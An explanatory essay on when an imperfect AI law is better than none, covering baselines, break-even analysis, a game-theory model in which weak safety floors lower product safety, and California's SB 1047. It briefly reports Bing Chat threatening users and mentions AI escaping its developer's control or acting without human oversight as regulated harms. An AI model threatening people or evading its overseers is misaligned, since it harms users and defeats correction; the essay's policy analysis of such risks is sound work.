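# When an imperfect AI rule is better than no rule

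## What it means for a rule to be better than no rule

Laws written specifically for artificial intelligence are recent. Early examples in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) include California's BOT Act of 2018, which restricts undisclosed bots in sales and elections, and a 2019 Illinois law on AI evaluation of job interviews. In 2021 the European Union proposed a much broader AI Act. By December 2024 hundreds of AI bills were under consideration in US state legislatures, according to *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, by the venture capitalist Martin Casado (2024). Some AI bills concern everyday harms such as biased hiring software. Others concern disasters, such as an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. Critics of both kinds of bill often complain that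 a bill misses the most serious risk or is badly drafted.

Such complaints are often correct, but they don't settle whether a legislature should pass the bill. Call a rule imperfect if it is weaker, narrower, vaguer or costlier than its own supporters would choose. Almost every statute is imperfect in this sense, because passing one takes compromise. An imperfect rule is still better than no rule if its benefits outweigh its harms, compared with what would happen if nobody adopted it. Much of the disagreement about AI bills is about that baseline.

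### The baseline

A bill should not be compared with the law a critic would have written unless that law is also on offer, which it usually is not. If it is, the comparison should include the probability that it would pass.

A rule should be compared with what would have happened over time without it, including changes that haven't happened yet. Take a law that makes frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) publish a safety framework (a plan for finding and limiting severe risks from their models). If every such company already publishes one, the law changes nothing on the day it takes effect, but it may make a difference later. If two of the companies would have dropped the practice once it became inconvenient, the law preserves those two frameworks from that date on. If it is a state law and Congress would have imposed the same duty a year later, only that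 year counts as the state law's effect.

The absence of a new AI rule also rarely means the absence of any law. Casado points out that every new computer system already falls under policies that governments have built up over decades. The baseline for comparison has to include those policies, companies' voluntary measures, and whatever the executive branch would do on its own.

When a US federal agency proposes a major regulation, it analyses the costs and benefits under Circular A-4, a guidance document from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the 2003 text, the agency measures them against a baseline, defined as the best assessment of "the way the world would look absent the proposed action". Analysts should account for market changes, other governments' rules and how far firms comply with existing rules. Where several baselines are reasonable and the choice matters,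 the agency should consider measuring costs and benefits against each. But the economist Dale Whittington, commenting on a draft revision of the circular in June 2023, wrote that the baseline rarely gets the attention it deserves in benefit-cost analysis.

*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that the revision OMB finished that November allowed both "without-statute" and "with-statute" baselines. The difference matters where Congress has already ordered an agency to regulate. The regulation may look large compared with the world before the statute but add very little compared with a world where the statute already exists.

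### The net effect as a sum

The gains and losses can go into one formula:

Net effect = (H + I + L) − (C + D + B + R)

| Symbol | Term | What goes into it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H | Harm avoided | The cut in the probability of a harm, times the size of the harm |
| I | Information gained | What people learn because of the rule, valued by the better decisions that follow |
| L | Later laws made easier | The rise in the chance of a good later law, times what that law would add |
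| C | Compliance cost | Money and staff time that firms and governments spend |
| D | Benefits delayed | What users lose while a useful product comes late or not at all |
| B | Better laws blocked | The chance that the rule prevents a better law, times what that law would have added |
| R | Care relaxed | Extra harm because people take less care once the rule exists |

Each entry is a difference from the baseline, averaged over possible outcomes and weighted by their probability. Expressing the entries in dollars makes them easier to add. Effects that nobody can price still count, and the analyst has to weigh them by judgement.

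The break-even reduction is the smallest cut in the probability of a harm that would justify a rule's costs. In an invented example, a law costs firms and the state $50 million a year and targets a disaster that would cost $10 billion. That is roughly 1,100 deaths at the standard $9 million "value of a statistical life" that Sunstein (2024) cites from US regulatory practice. If every other term is zero, the law breaks even when it cuts the yearly probability of the disaster by 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points, because $10 billion times 0.005 is $50 million.

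If there is also a 20% chance that the law blocks a later one that would have been worth another $200 million a year, that adds $40 million to B. The total to recover becomes $90 million, and the break-even reduction rises to 0.9 points. This political side effect nearly doubles the reduction the law must achieve, even though its text and compliance cost are unchanged.

The baseline probability of the disaster limits what any law can achieve. If it is 0.3% a year without the law, even a law that removed the danger entirely would fall short of break-even. At 1%, the law would have to remove nine-tenths of the risk. The break-even reduction also depends on the size of the disaster, falling from 0.9 points to 0.09 for a $100 billion disaster and to 0.009 for a $1 trillion one. A larger disaster strengthens the case for a rule only if the rule lowers the risk, because the same multiplication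 applies to R. If the rule makes people slightly careless and raises the probability of the $1 trillion disaster by 0.009 points, that also costs $90 million a year. With stakes of that size, whether a rule raises or lowers the risk matters far more than what it costs to comply.

A rule's subject matter is a poor guide to its net effect, as another invented pair of laws shows. One law makes sellers of voice-cloning software check who their customers are. It costs $2 million a year and prevents a tenth of the $50 million a year that the public loses to voice-cloning scams, for a net gain of $3 million. The other law names human extinction in its opening clause and orders companies to file a document that they already publish and would have kept publishing anyway. Filing costs $1 million a year, doesn't change the probability of extinction and gives nobody new information, so the net effect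 is a loss of $1 million. A greater danger makes a law more valuable only if the law reduces that danger. If the second law cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by even a thousandth of a percentage point, it would prevent an expected $10 million in losses a year, for a net gain of $9 million.

### Second best, and the comparison with perfection

Two old economics papers explain why knowing that a rule is a step in the right direction, or that it falls short of what we need, isn't enough to tell whether it is better than no rule.

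In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster considered an economy that has to meet several conditions to reach its best possible state but cannot meet one of them. They proved that meeting all the others is generally not the next best option, and that meeting more of the conditions can leave people worse off than meeting fewer.

A polluting monopoly is the standard illustration (the numbers are again invented). Buyers take one more unit for every dollar that the price falls below $100. Each unit costs $20 to make and does $40 of damage to the neighbours, so society gains from a unit only if a buyer values it above $60, and the best output is 40 units. Competing firms would ignore the damage and make 80 units. A monopolist holds back output to keep the price up and makes 40, which gives society a gain of $800. Breaking up the monopoly without reducing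 the pollution per unit would cut that gain to zero, although breaking up monopolies is normally an improvement.

Bryan and Teodoridis report a model by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which AI could present the same kind of puzzle. Tougher competition makes it harder for a scrupulous firm to make a sale, but it also means the firm gives up less profit by being scrupulous. So one can't say in advance whether society does better with an open AI market or with a tightly regulated one that only a few firms can enter. Second-best theory removes the presumption in favour of partial rules without creating one against them, so judging a particular rule requires looking at how it interacts with the problems it leaves alone.

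In *Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint* (1969), Harold Demsetz objected to economists who showed that a market falls short of an ideal and concluded that government should step in. He called this the "nirvana" approach, because it compares a real arrangement with an imaginary one, and argued for comparing real institutions with each other. Applied to AI, this means that showing companies underinvest in safety isn't enough to show that a given statute would do better with the staff and budget its enforcers will really have. Nor can we conclude that companies would do better without the statute just because it falls short of a good law.

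### Break-even analysis in official guidance

The break-even calculation is a standard tool for regulators who can price a rule's costs but not its benefits. *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, introduces it as one way to include values that economists can't yet quantify in an otherwise quantitative analysis. The legal scholar Sunstein gives the example of a US rule on rear visibility in cars. To justify going ahead, the Department of Transportation pointed to things it couldn't quantify: many of the potential victims were very young children, in some cases the driver would be the child's own parent, and better visibility would also make parking easier. In a break-even analysis, the department would calculate how large those unpriced benefits had to be to close the gap between the priced benefits and the costs, and officials would then judge whether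 they plausibly were that large.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 recommends this method, which it calls threshold analysis. OMB treats the result as one aid to a decision, while some legal scholars would treat it as decisive in most cases where full quantification is impossible.

OMB replaced the 2003 text of the circular in November 2023. In January 2025 the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed OMB to revoke the new version and bring back the old one, and Febrizio and colleagues date the switch to February 2025. The 2003 text, including its break-even analysis, is again the official guidance. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, calls the circular a durable framework that has lasted through six administrations. The switch also removed a provision directly relevant to AI. The 2023 version encouraged agencies to consider rules that would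 produce data for later reviews, particularly where costs and benefits were uncertain, which amounts to giving weight to I in the formula.

The same executive order contains a "ten-for-one rule", under which an agency that proposes one new regulation must pick at least ten existing ones to repeal. This is a different kind of test, because a regulation with a large positive net effect could fail it if the agency couldn't find ten others to repeal. None of this guidance binds Congress or the state legislatures, where most of the argument over American AI law takes place, so legislators can vote on an AI bill even if no one has estimated its net effect.

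### When people disagree about the probabilities

Estimates of the probability of an AI disaster differ by large factors, and an analyst who picks one number will convince only people who already accept it, so a range is more useful. Suppose sceptics put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1% and worriers put it at 5%, and suppose the law would remove between a tenth and a third of the risk. The law would then cut the yearly chance by between 0.01 and about 1.7 percentage points. The law from the earlier example has to recover $90 million a year. If a disaster would cost $10 billion, the law has to cut the chance by 0.9 points, which falls inside the range, so the two camps have to argue about the odds. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the law has to cut the chance by only 0.009 points. It then barely passes on the sceptics' own figures, and the two camps only have to argue about whether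 it would remove even a tenth of the risk.

Waiting is also a choice, and it has a value that depends on what people will learn in the meantime and on whether they can undo the step. Another invented case: a law costs $50 million a year, and there is an even chance that the danger it addresses is real. If the danger is real the law prevents $150 million of harm a year, and if not it prevents nothing. After one year the truth comes out. Over ten years, ignoring interest, the options compare like this:

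| Choice | Expected net effect, $ million |
| --- | --- |
| Adopt now, with no possibility of repeal | 250 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, then decide | 450 |
| Adopt now, repeal after a year if the danger proves unreal | 475 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt anyway | 225 |

Waiting is better than passing a law that nobody can repeal, but worse than passing one that the legislature can easily repeal. In the last row, the truth would have come out only through the law's own reporting requirements, so the legislature learns nothing by waiting a year. Because the comparison depends on how easily a law can be repealed, expiry dates and review clauses can matter as much as the substance of a bill. In practice, repeal is seldom easy, and a weak law can also stand in the way of a stronger one, a problem that economists call lock-in.

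The 2003 circular takes a similar position. An agency facing serious uncertainty should first consider doing more research. If it regulates without waiting, it should explain why the drawbacks of delay, including harm to the public, outweigh the value of knowing more. Another reason not to wait is that some harms are irreversible. Bryan and Teodoridis cite theoretical work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on harms that are irreversible and correlated across industries. That work supports keeping AI out of high-risk settings, such as nuclear plants, until experience in safer sectors has shown that the harms are unlikely.

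### Is AI risk too uncertain to justify rules?

Some writers think the uncertainty itself rules out regulation. Casado, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, argues that governments should depart from existing policy only once they understand AI's "marginal risk", the new danger it adds to that of other computer systems. He cites earlier warnings that did not come true. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models had since been in use for years with, in his view, minimal effect on security threats. Deepfakes did not skew the 2024 US presidential election. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI aren't meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate them.

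A few years without a disaster are weak evidence about the risk of a rare one, though. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, there is a 95% chance of getting through five years without one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would get through nine flights about 39% of the time. Casado was also writing about the models of 2024, and the risk from stronger models may differ.

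Bryan and Teodoridis have a better argument, that regulators who act in ignorance may aim at the wrong thing or stop the experiments that would have solved the problem. The EU's 2021 draft ran to over 100 pages but never used the phrase "large language model". In the 1950s engineers were studying dozens of types of nuclear reactor, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". The world ended up with light water reactors, which even at the time did not look like the most promising design for efficiency or safety. A cap on the size of AI models could go wrong in the same way if, as some evidence suggests, larger models are easier to align with what their users intend. Bryan and Teodoridis accept that regulation has a role, but they would restrict developers in advance only for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms. Otherwise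 they would rely more on liability after the fact and on rules that governments can easily change.

I find no reason in the reactor story to reject every early rule.

The Commission was choosing between designs, which a duty to report test results does not require. Liability also has a gap, because a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

The reply to the sceptics is that uncertainty doesn't favour inaction either. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) notes that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact odds. He also thinks rough odds for AI are possible. The method is to estimate three chances by analogy with past events and multiply them: that someone builds AI beyond human ability, that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend, and that this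 ends in extinction. This works, but multiplying the estimates also compounds their uncertainty. If each chance could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, the product ranges from 0.1% to 51%.

For cases like this, Tokson recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He grants that a rule can still fail if the innovation it impedes is worth more than the harm it prevents. Maximin favours a rule only if the rule improves the worst case, and people often dispute whether an imperfect rule does.

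*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* responds to the demand for evidence by noting that companies hold much of it and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. The post therefore separates substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from process rules, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts. Thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule is how the evidence gets collected. This holds only if the rule reveals information that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

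The larger a rule's break-even reduction, the more evidence we should ask for. If a disaster would cost $10 billion, a reporting rule that costs $2 million a year has to cut the yearly probability by 0.02 percentage points to break even, and the information it produces may be worth the cost on its own. A restriction that costs $5 billion a year has to cut the probability by 50 percentage points.

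### How a rule can do harm

A low price doesn't make a rule safe to adopt, because compliance cost is only one of the ways in which rules do damage:

- Firms and agencies spend money and staff time on compliance that would have done more good elsewhere.
- A useful product, or a safer one, reaches people late or never.
- People take less care because they wrongly believe that the rule has dealt with the danger (false assurance).
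- A weak rule makes a stronger one harder to pass or enforce later (lock-in).
- A higher level of government bars lower levels from making or enforcing their own rules (preemption) and puts little in their place.
- The rule or the regulator comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain (regulatory capture).
- Fixed costs drive out small firms and leave the market to a few large ones.
- Developers or users move to places and products that the rule doesn't cover.
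- Safety staff work on what the rule lists and neglect what it leaves out.
- Requirements written around today's methods shut out better ones.
- A duty to report problems gives firms a reason not to look for them.
- A safety rule leaves safety lower than it would have been with no rule (backfiring), which one formal model shows can happen when a standard is too weak.

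## A model in which a weak safety standard makes AI products less safe

Many AI products are made by at least two companies, one that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) use game theory to work out how a safety rule for one of these companies changes what the other does. They show that a standard for the finished product alone can make it less safe than it would be with no rule, if the standard is slightly below the level that products already reach. The company that builds the model spends less on safety, and the company that adapts it does only what the law requires.

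In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duty on their suppliers, who could then relax their own checks. The headline of a Gizmodo article, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026), overstates the result, because in the model some weak rules make products less safe and others change nothing. A rule that requires more safety than products already have will raise it, unless the rule is so strict that the firms abandon the product.

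### How the game works

The players are a developer, which builds the general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for one use. They move in a fixed order:

1. A regulator announces two minimum safety levels, or floors: one for the model when the developer hands it over, and one for the finished product. Either can be zero.
2. The developer decides how much to invest in safety, or stays out.
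3. The specialist sees what the developer has done and adds to it, or stays out.
4. The product earns revenue, which the two firms split in fixed shares.

If either firm stays out, there is no product and both earn nothing. Each firm cares only about its own profit.

The full model also lets the firms invest in performance, but the mechanism is easiest to see when safety is the only thing they can improve. Let *g* be the safety level the developer reaches and *s* the level of the finished product. Buyers pay *r* for each unit of safety, the developer's share of revenue is δ, and *a* and *b* set how expensive safety is for each firm:

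Developer's profit = δ*rs* − *ag*²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)*rs* − *b*(*s* − *g*)²

The squares mean that each extra unit of safety costs a firm more than the one before, so splitting the work between two firms costs less than having one do it all.

With no rule, the specialist adds safety until adding more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. It therefore adds (1 − δ)*r*/2*b*, however much the developer has already added. Each unit the developer adds thus makes the finished product one unit safer and earns the developer δ*r*, which is its reason to invest.

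A binding floor on the finished product removes that reason. The specialist has to bring the product up to a fixed level anyway, so an extra unit of safety from the developer saves the specialist some work but leaves the product and its revenue unchanged. The developer then does best by investing as little as it can without driving the specialist out of the market.

### A worked example

In a simple example, *a*, *b* and *r* all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. With no rule, each firm adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

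Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.38 in the finished product and nothing from the developer. The product already exceeds that level without the rule. Under the rule, however, if the developer invests nothing, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.38. The developer then receives 0.19 at no cost, slightly more than the 0.1875 it keeps without the rule. The specialist also receives 0.19, spends 0.1444 and keeps 0.0456, which is still better than leaving. The developer therefore invests nothing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.38.

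If each unit of safety prevents the same amount of harm, the specialist's extra 0.13 counts as harm avoided (H) in the net-effect formula, and the developer's 0.25 reduction counts as care relaxed (R). The developer correctly expects the specialist to bring the product up to the floor, but the floor is lower than the level the two firms used to reach together. Nobody holds a false belief, so this isn't a case of false assurance.

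The developer gains from withdrawing when half the floor exceeds 0.1875, that is, when the floor exceeds 0.375. Floors below that have no effect. Floors between 0.375 and 0.5 lower safety to the level of the floor, so the worst choice is a floor just above 0.375, which reduces the product's safety by a quarter. Floors above 0.5 raise safety. The specialist's profit reaches zero at 0.5, so under a stricter floor the developer contributes only enough to keep the specialist in business. Above 2, neither firm can make the product profitable and it disappears.

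| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product floor of 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product floor of 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| Product floor of 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Product floor of 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
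| Developer floor of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| Developer floor of 0.5, product floor of 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor on the developer alone never backfires here, because the specialist still adds its usual 0.25. A strict floor on the product alone doesn't backfire either. A product floor of 1 doubles safety without any duty on the developer, although Yildirim reports the lesson as a need for rules that are strict and also cover the developer. But this floor divides the work badly. The specialist earns nothing, so any expense that the example leaves out would push it to quit.

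The regulator can also fix the weak rule by adding a developer floor of 0.25, which is what the developer was already investing. By itself this floor would change nothing, but combined with the product floor of 0.38, it stops the developer from withdrawing, and safety stays at 0.5. So a legal duty to continue a voluntary practice can be worth having even if nobody was about to abandon it, because another rule may give firms a reason to.

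### How a rule can raise both firms' profits

In the last row of the table, the two floors force each firm to double its investment, yet both firms end up richer. Why don't they invest that much without a law?

Suppose the developer and the specialist agree to add 0.5 each. Once the developer has added its 0.5, the specialist earns 0.25 if it adds 0.5 as promised, but 0.3125 if it adds only 0.25. Breaking the promise would leave the developer with 0.125, less than the 0.1875 it gets without a deal. The developer can foresee this, so the deal fails. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting.

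The two floors solve the problem by making the promise binding, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device". They point out that both firms would be willing to pay for such a rule. If so, a company's support for a rule that binds it is weak evidence of regulatory capture, since the company may want to ensure that its business partners do their share.

A contract could in principle replace regulation as a commitment device. The firms in the model can agree only on how to split revenue, and Laufer and colleagues note that richer contracts might give different results. If a regulator can measure safety well enough to enforce a minimum, a developer and a large customer can perhaps measure it well enough to write it into their contract, and could then reach a safety level of 1 without the law. The case for regulation is stronger where a developer has thousands of small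 customers and can't check on each of them.

### The general results

Two theorems show that neither effect depends on the numbers chosen above. In the safety-only game, whenever the cost coefficients are positive and both firms get some of the revenue, some floor on the finished product makes it less safe than it would be with no rule. Under the same conditions, some pair of floors, each slightly above what the firms would do anyway, raises safety and both firms' profits. In the example, floors of 0.26 for the developer and 0.52 for the product raise each firm's profit from 0.1875 to 0.1924.

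The published model adds performance, which also costs money and brings in revenue. Work on safety may make performance cheaper or more expensive, or have no effect on it. In an earlier draft, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), the proofs show that some weak product floor backfires in every game with costs of this squared form where both firms would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. That includes all games where the two kinds of work help each other or don't interact, and those where they interfere mildly. (The draft's theorem puts the floor just below the developer's own contribution. This must be a slip for the finished product's level, since a floor of 0.24 changes nothing in the example.)

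The result about higher profits holds under a narrower condition. Where safety and performance strongly reinforce each other, the market may already reward firms for investing in both, and requiring them to invest more may not raise their profits. Regulation could still improve safety in those cases, but the firms would have no reason to welcome it.

When performance and safety don't interact, the safety figures in the example stay the same, and the backfiring range is still 0.375 to 0.5. But performance gives the specialist other income to pay for safety, so the developer can free-ride, contributing nothing to safety, until the product floor reaches 0.75 instead of 0.5.

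The firms might also renegotiate after learning of the rule, and the specialist might demand a larger share of the revenue for the extra work. Laufer and colleagues simulated nearly 50,000 games with different floors and revenue splits, and tried three standard models of bargaining. Some floors reduced safety under all three, but the range of such floors was narrow and the loss modest. A wider range of floors made both firms better off.

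These results show that a weak rule can backfire, but not how often real ones do. Laufer and colleagues warn against reading their figures as measurements of any actual law. Anyone applying the model to a bill has to check whether the model's assumptions fit.

### When the assumptions fail

The finding that a weak standard can make products less safe fits ordinary product safety better than catastrophic risk, because it depends on the assumption that buyers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, the firms in the model would invest nothing in it, and no minimum standard could reduce safety. A hospital will pay for a notes tool that doesn't invent symptoms, but it has much less reason to pay for protecting strangers from someone who uses the underlying AI model to help build a weapon.

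Developers spend money on preventing catastrophes partly for reasons outside the model, such as lawsuits, reputation and the moral beliefs of their staff. A safety standard for hospital software leaves most of those reasons in place. The profits in the model also leave out harm to third parties, so a rule's effect on the two firms' profits doesn't by itself show whether the rule is good for society.

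A second assumption is that safety is a single quantity that either firm can supply. But Laufer himself writes in Fast Company Middle East that the specialist adapting a model cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the developer. If the standard tests for those weaknesses and the developer stops working on them, the specialist can't comply and the developer loses its revenue along with the product, so it doesn't profit from stopping.

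The result also depends on the form of the rule. The model's floor applies to the safety of the finished product, whoever supplied it. Suppose the law instead required the specialist to add at least 0.3 units of safety itself, however much the developer had added. Each unit from the developer would still make the product safer and bring in revenue, so the developer would still add 0.25, and safety would rise to 0.55. Rules that require users of AI to take particular steps, such as auditing hiring software for bias, are more like this second rule than the first.

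The game also has only one developer. Laufer and colleagues leave open what competition would do, but the example suggests that it could weaken the effect considerably. Under the 0.38 floor, a specialist earns 0.046 with a developer that has stopped investing and would earn 0.188 with a rival that still adds 0.25, so a specialist that can compare models and switch between them would leave. The effect depends on the developer's share of revenue as well. With 10% instead of half, the developer has less to save by withdrawing, the backfiring range shrinks to between 0.475 and 0.5, and the largest possible loss of safety is 5%.

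Having several specialists can make things worse, however. Suppose one developer supplies both a hospital product and a legal product, with the same costs and shares as before. With no rule, the developer invests 0.5 because it earns a reward from both products, and each product reaches 0.75. A strict floor of 0.9 on the hospital product alone removes half of that reward, so the developer cuts its investment to 0.25. The hospital product rises to 0.9, and the rule would look successful to anyone who evaluated only that product. But the legal product falls to 0.5, and average safety across the two products drops from 0.75 to 0.7.

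The model also assumes that firms always comply or leave the market, and the result for the 0.38 floor depends heavily on this assumption. If the specialist might ignore the rule without penalty, the developer cuts back on safety only when it thinks compliance is at least 96% likely, because otherwise it risks losing revenue on a less safe product. Poor enforcement therefore prevents this particular weak rule from backfiring.

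With stricter floors, poor enforcement has the opposite effect. Suppose the floor is 0.6 and there is an even chance that the specialist ignores it. The developer then halves its investment to 0.125. The product's safety is 0.6 if the specialist complies and 0.375 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.4875, which is lower than the 0.5 the firms would have reached with no rule. If the specialist were certain to comply, the same floor would have raised safety by a fifth. Whether a standard is too weak therefore depends on the chance that firms obey it as well as on the floor it sets.

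### Other models of AI regulation

A rule can also do harm by slowing down work that was worth the risk. Suppose several companies are racing to dominate a field with AI. Each can take safety precautions, which slow it down, or skip them and risk a disaster that wipes out its gains. A rule that requires precautions helps when skipping them benefits the company but harms society more than the extra speed helps it. If the danger to the companies is high enough, they are careful anyway and the rule adds little. If the risk is low, society gains more from speed than from precautions, and a rule that slows everyone down does harm.

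Taxes and limits on resources aren't always the right response to a race either, according to a working paper described by UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school. The paper finds merit in limiting the number of competitors and supporting the rest, so they can work on safety as well as capability. It also considers a government-backed project that puts safety ahead of speed, which could encourage private competitors to be more careful.

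*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a single developer, with no race or supply chain, that doesn't know how harmful its product will be. The developer chooses how far to go beyond existing technology, and the further it goes, the more uncertain the harm. Some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, so the developer has too little reason to hold back.

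The textbook remedy is a tax equal to the harm. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, the government can wait and charge the developer for whatever damage occurs. This fails under limited liability, because a developer will ignore any damage beyond the most it can be made to pay. The alternative is to charge for the expected harm in advance. To do that, the regulator would need to know what the developer believes about the risks, and Guerreiro and colleagues show that the developer has an incentive to feign pessimism. This is probably because a developer who already fears the harm needs a smaller tax to restrain it.

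They conclude that such taxes are too complicated to use in practice and turn to testing combined with approval. The developer releases the product to a small group, everyone learns something about the harm, and the regulator decides whether to allow a wider release. In an invented example, a product brings its users $10 million of benefit and does either $4 million or $14 million of harm, with equal odds. Releasing it untested has an expected value of $1 million. If a test reveals the harm in advance, the regulator approves the product only if the harm is $4 million, and the expected value rises to $3 million. The test is therefore worth running if it costs less than $2 million.

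Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that under this policy the developer may still choose a product that is more or less ambitious than society would want, because the regulator can only accept or refuse what it is offered. But the regulator doesn't have to guess how safe products would be without the rule, as it does when setting a minimum standard. In the model of Laufer and his co-authors, a weak standard lowers safety because the regulator gets that guess wrong.

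## California's SB 1047: a bill vetoed for giving false assurance

In the model of Laufer and his co-authors, a weak rule lowers safety without misleading anyone. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, raised a different concern when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it left out smaller models that might turn out to be just as dangerous.

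State senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill that February. The final version passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9 (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*).

### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. It also covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million to fine-tune (further train) a covered model. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models were at about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, so the bill was aimed at the next generation.

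The bill was about "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from an AI system acting with little human oversight, if the same act would be a serious crime when done by a person.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, and be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy the developer controlled. The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol describing the tests it would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had complied. The developer had to publish a copy, with redactions to protect trade secrets and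 public safety.

The bill would have required the developer to assess before release whether the model could cause a critical harm, and to keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

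The whistleblower clause was broader than the rest of the bill. It protected employees of a covered developer who warned the state about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law and the model in question was too small for the bill to cover.

The bill would have let the attorney general sue developers for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation, if a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a model at the $100 million minimum, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, as well as an injunction before any harm happened. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how its framework compared with those of similar developers.

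### What the amendments changed

An early version of the bill was harsher. Dean Ball, a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, objected in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (Ball, 2024) that developers would have to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no "hazardous capability". He pointed out that this is very hard to promise about a general-purpose tool.

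In June, Wiener added the $100 million floor. Until then, the bill had also covered cheaper models if they were as capable as a 10^26-operation model of 2024. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, said he thought this was the most damaging change. Computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, so every year a developer could build a more capable model without reaching $100 million. He conceded that the bill would still cover the biggest models, and that nobody could now plausibly claim it would hit academics or small businesses.

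The investor Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a version of that claim anyway in a letter dated 2 August. It argued that startups "routinely" exceed the $100 million threshold, citing some that had raised more than that from investors. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model. The firm also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, although that figure applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered.

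Other objections were better founded. In July, the AI developer Anthropic (2024) told legislators it would support the bill only if they amended it. Its own safety framework was less than a year old, and applying it to a product for the first time had exposed many ambiguities. State officials could easily be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. Anthropic wanted companies to write and publish their own plans, and to share liability for a disaster if a defect in their plan contributed to it.

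Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that work on open AI models, complained that the phrase "reasonable assurance" had no clear meaning. They compared an AI developer to the maker of a word processor, who can't promise that nobody will type a ransom note on it.

Wiener amended the bill again on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, explained most of the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table combines the June and August amendments.

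| Objection | Earlier text | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bill will catch academics and small firms | 10^26 operations, or equal capability | 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Startups that adapt someone else's model will become liable | A fine-tuning threshold with no minimum cost | A $10 million minimum that no agency can change |
| Nobody can switch off copies of an open model | Shutdown wording that seemed to reach other people's copies | Only copies the developer controls |
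| Nobody can guarantee how others will use a model | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law |
| The threat of prosecution will deter developers | Certificates under penalty of perjury | Signed statements, with no new criminal liability |
| The state will punish firms when nothing has gone wrong | Civil penalties without harm | Penalties only for harm or imminent threat, though injunctions remain |
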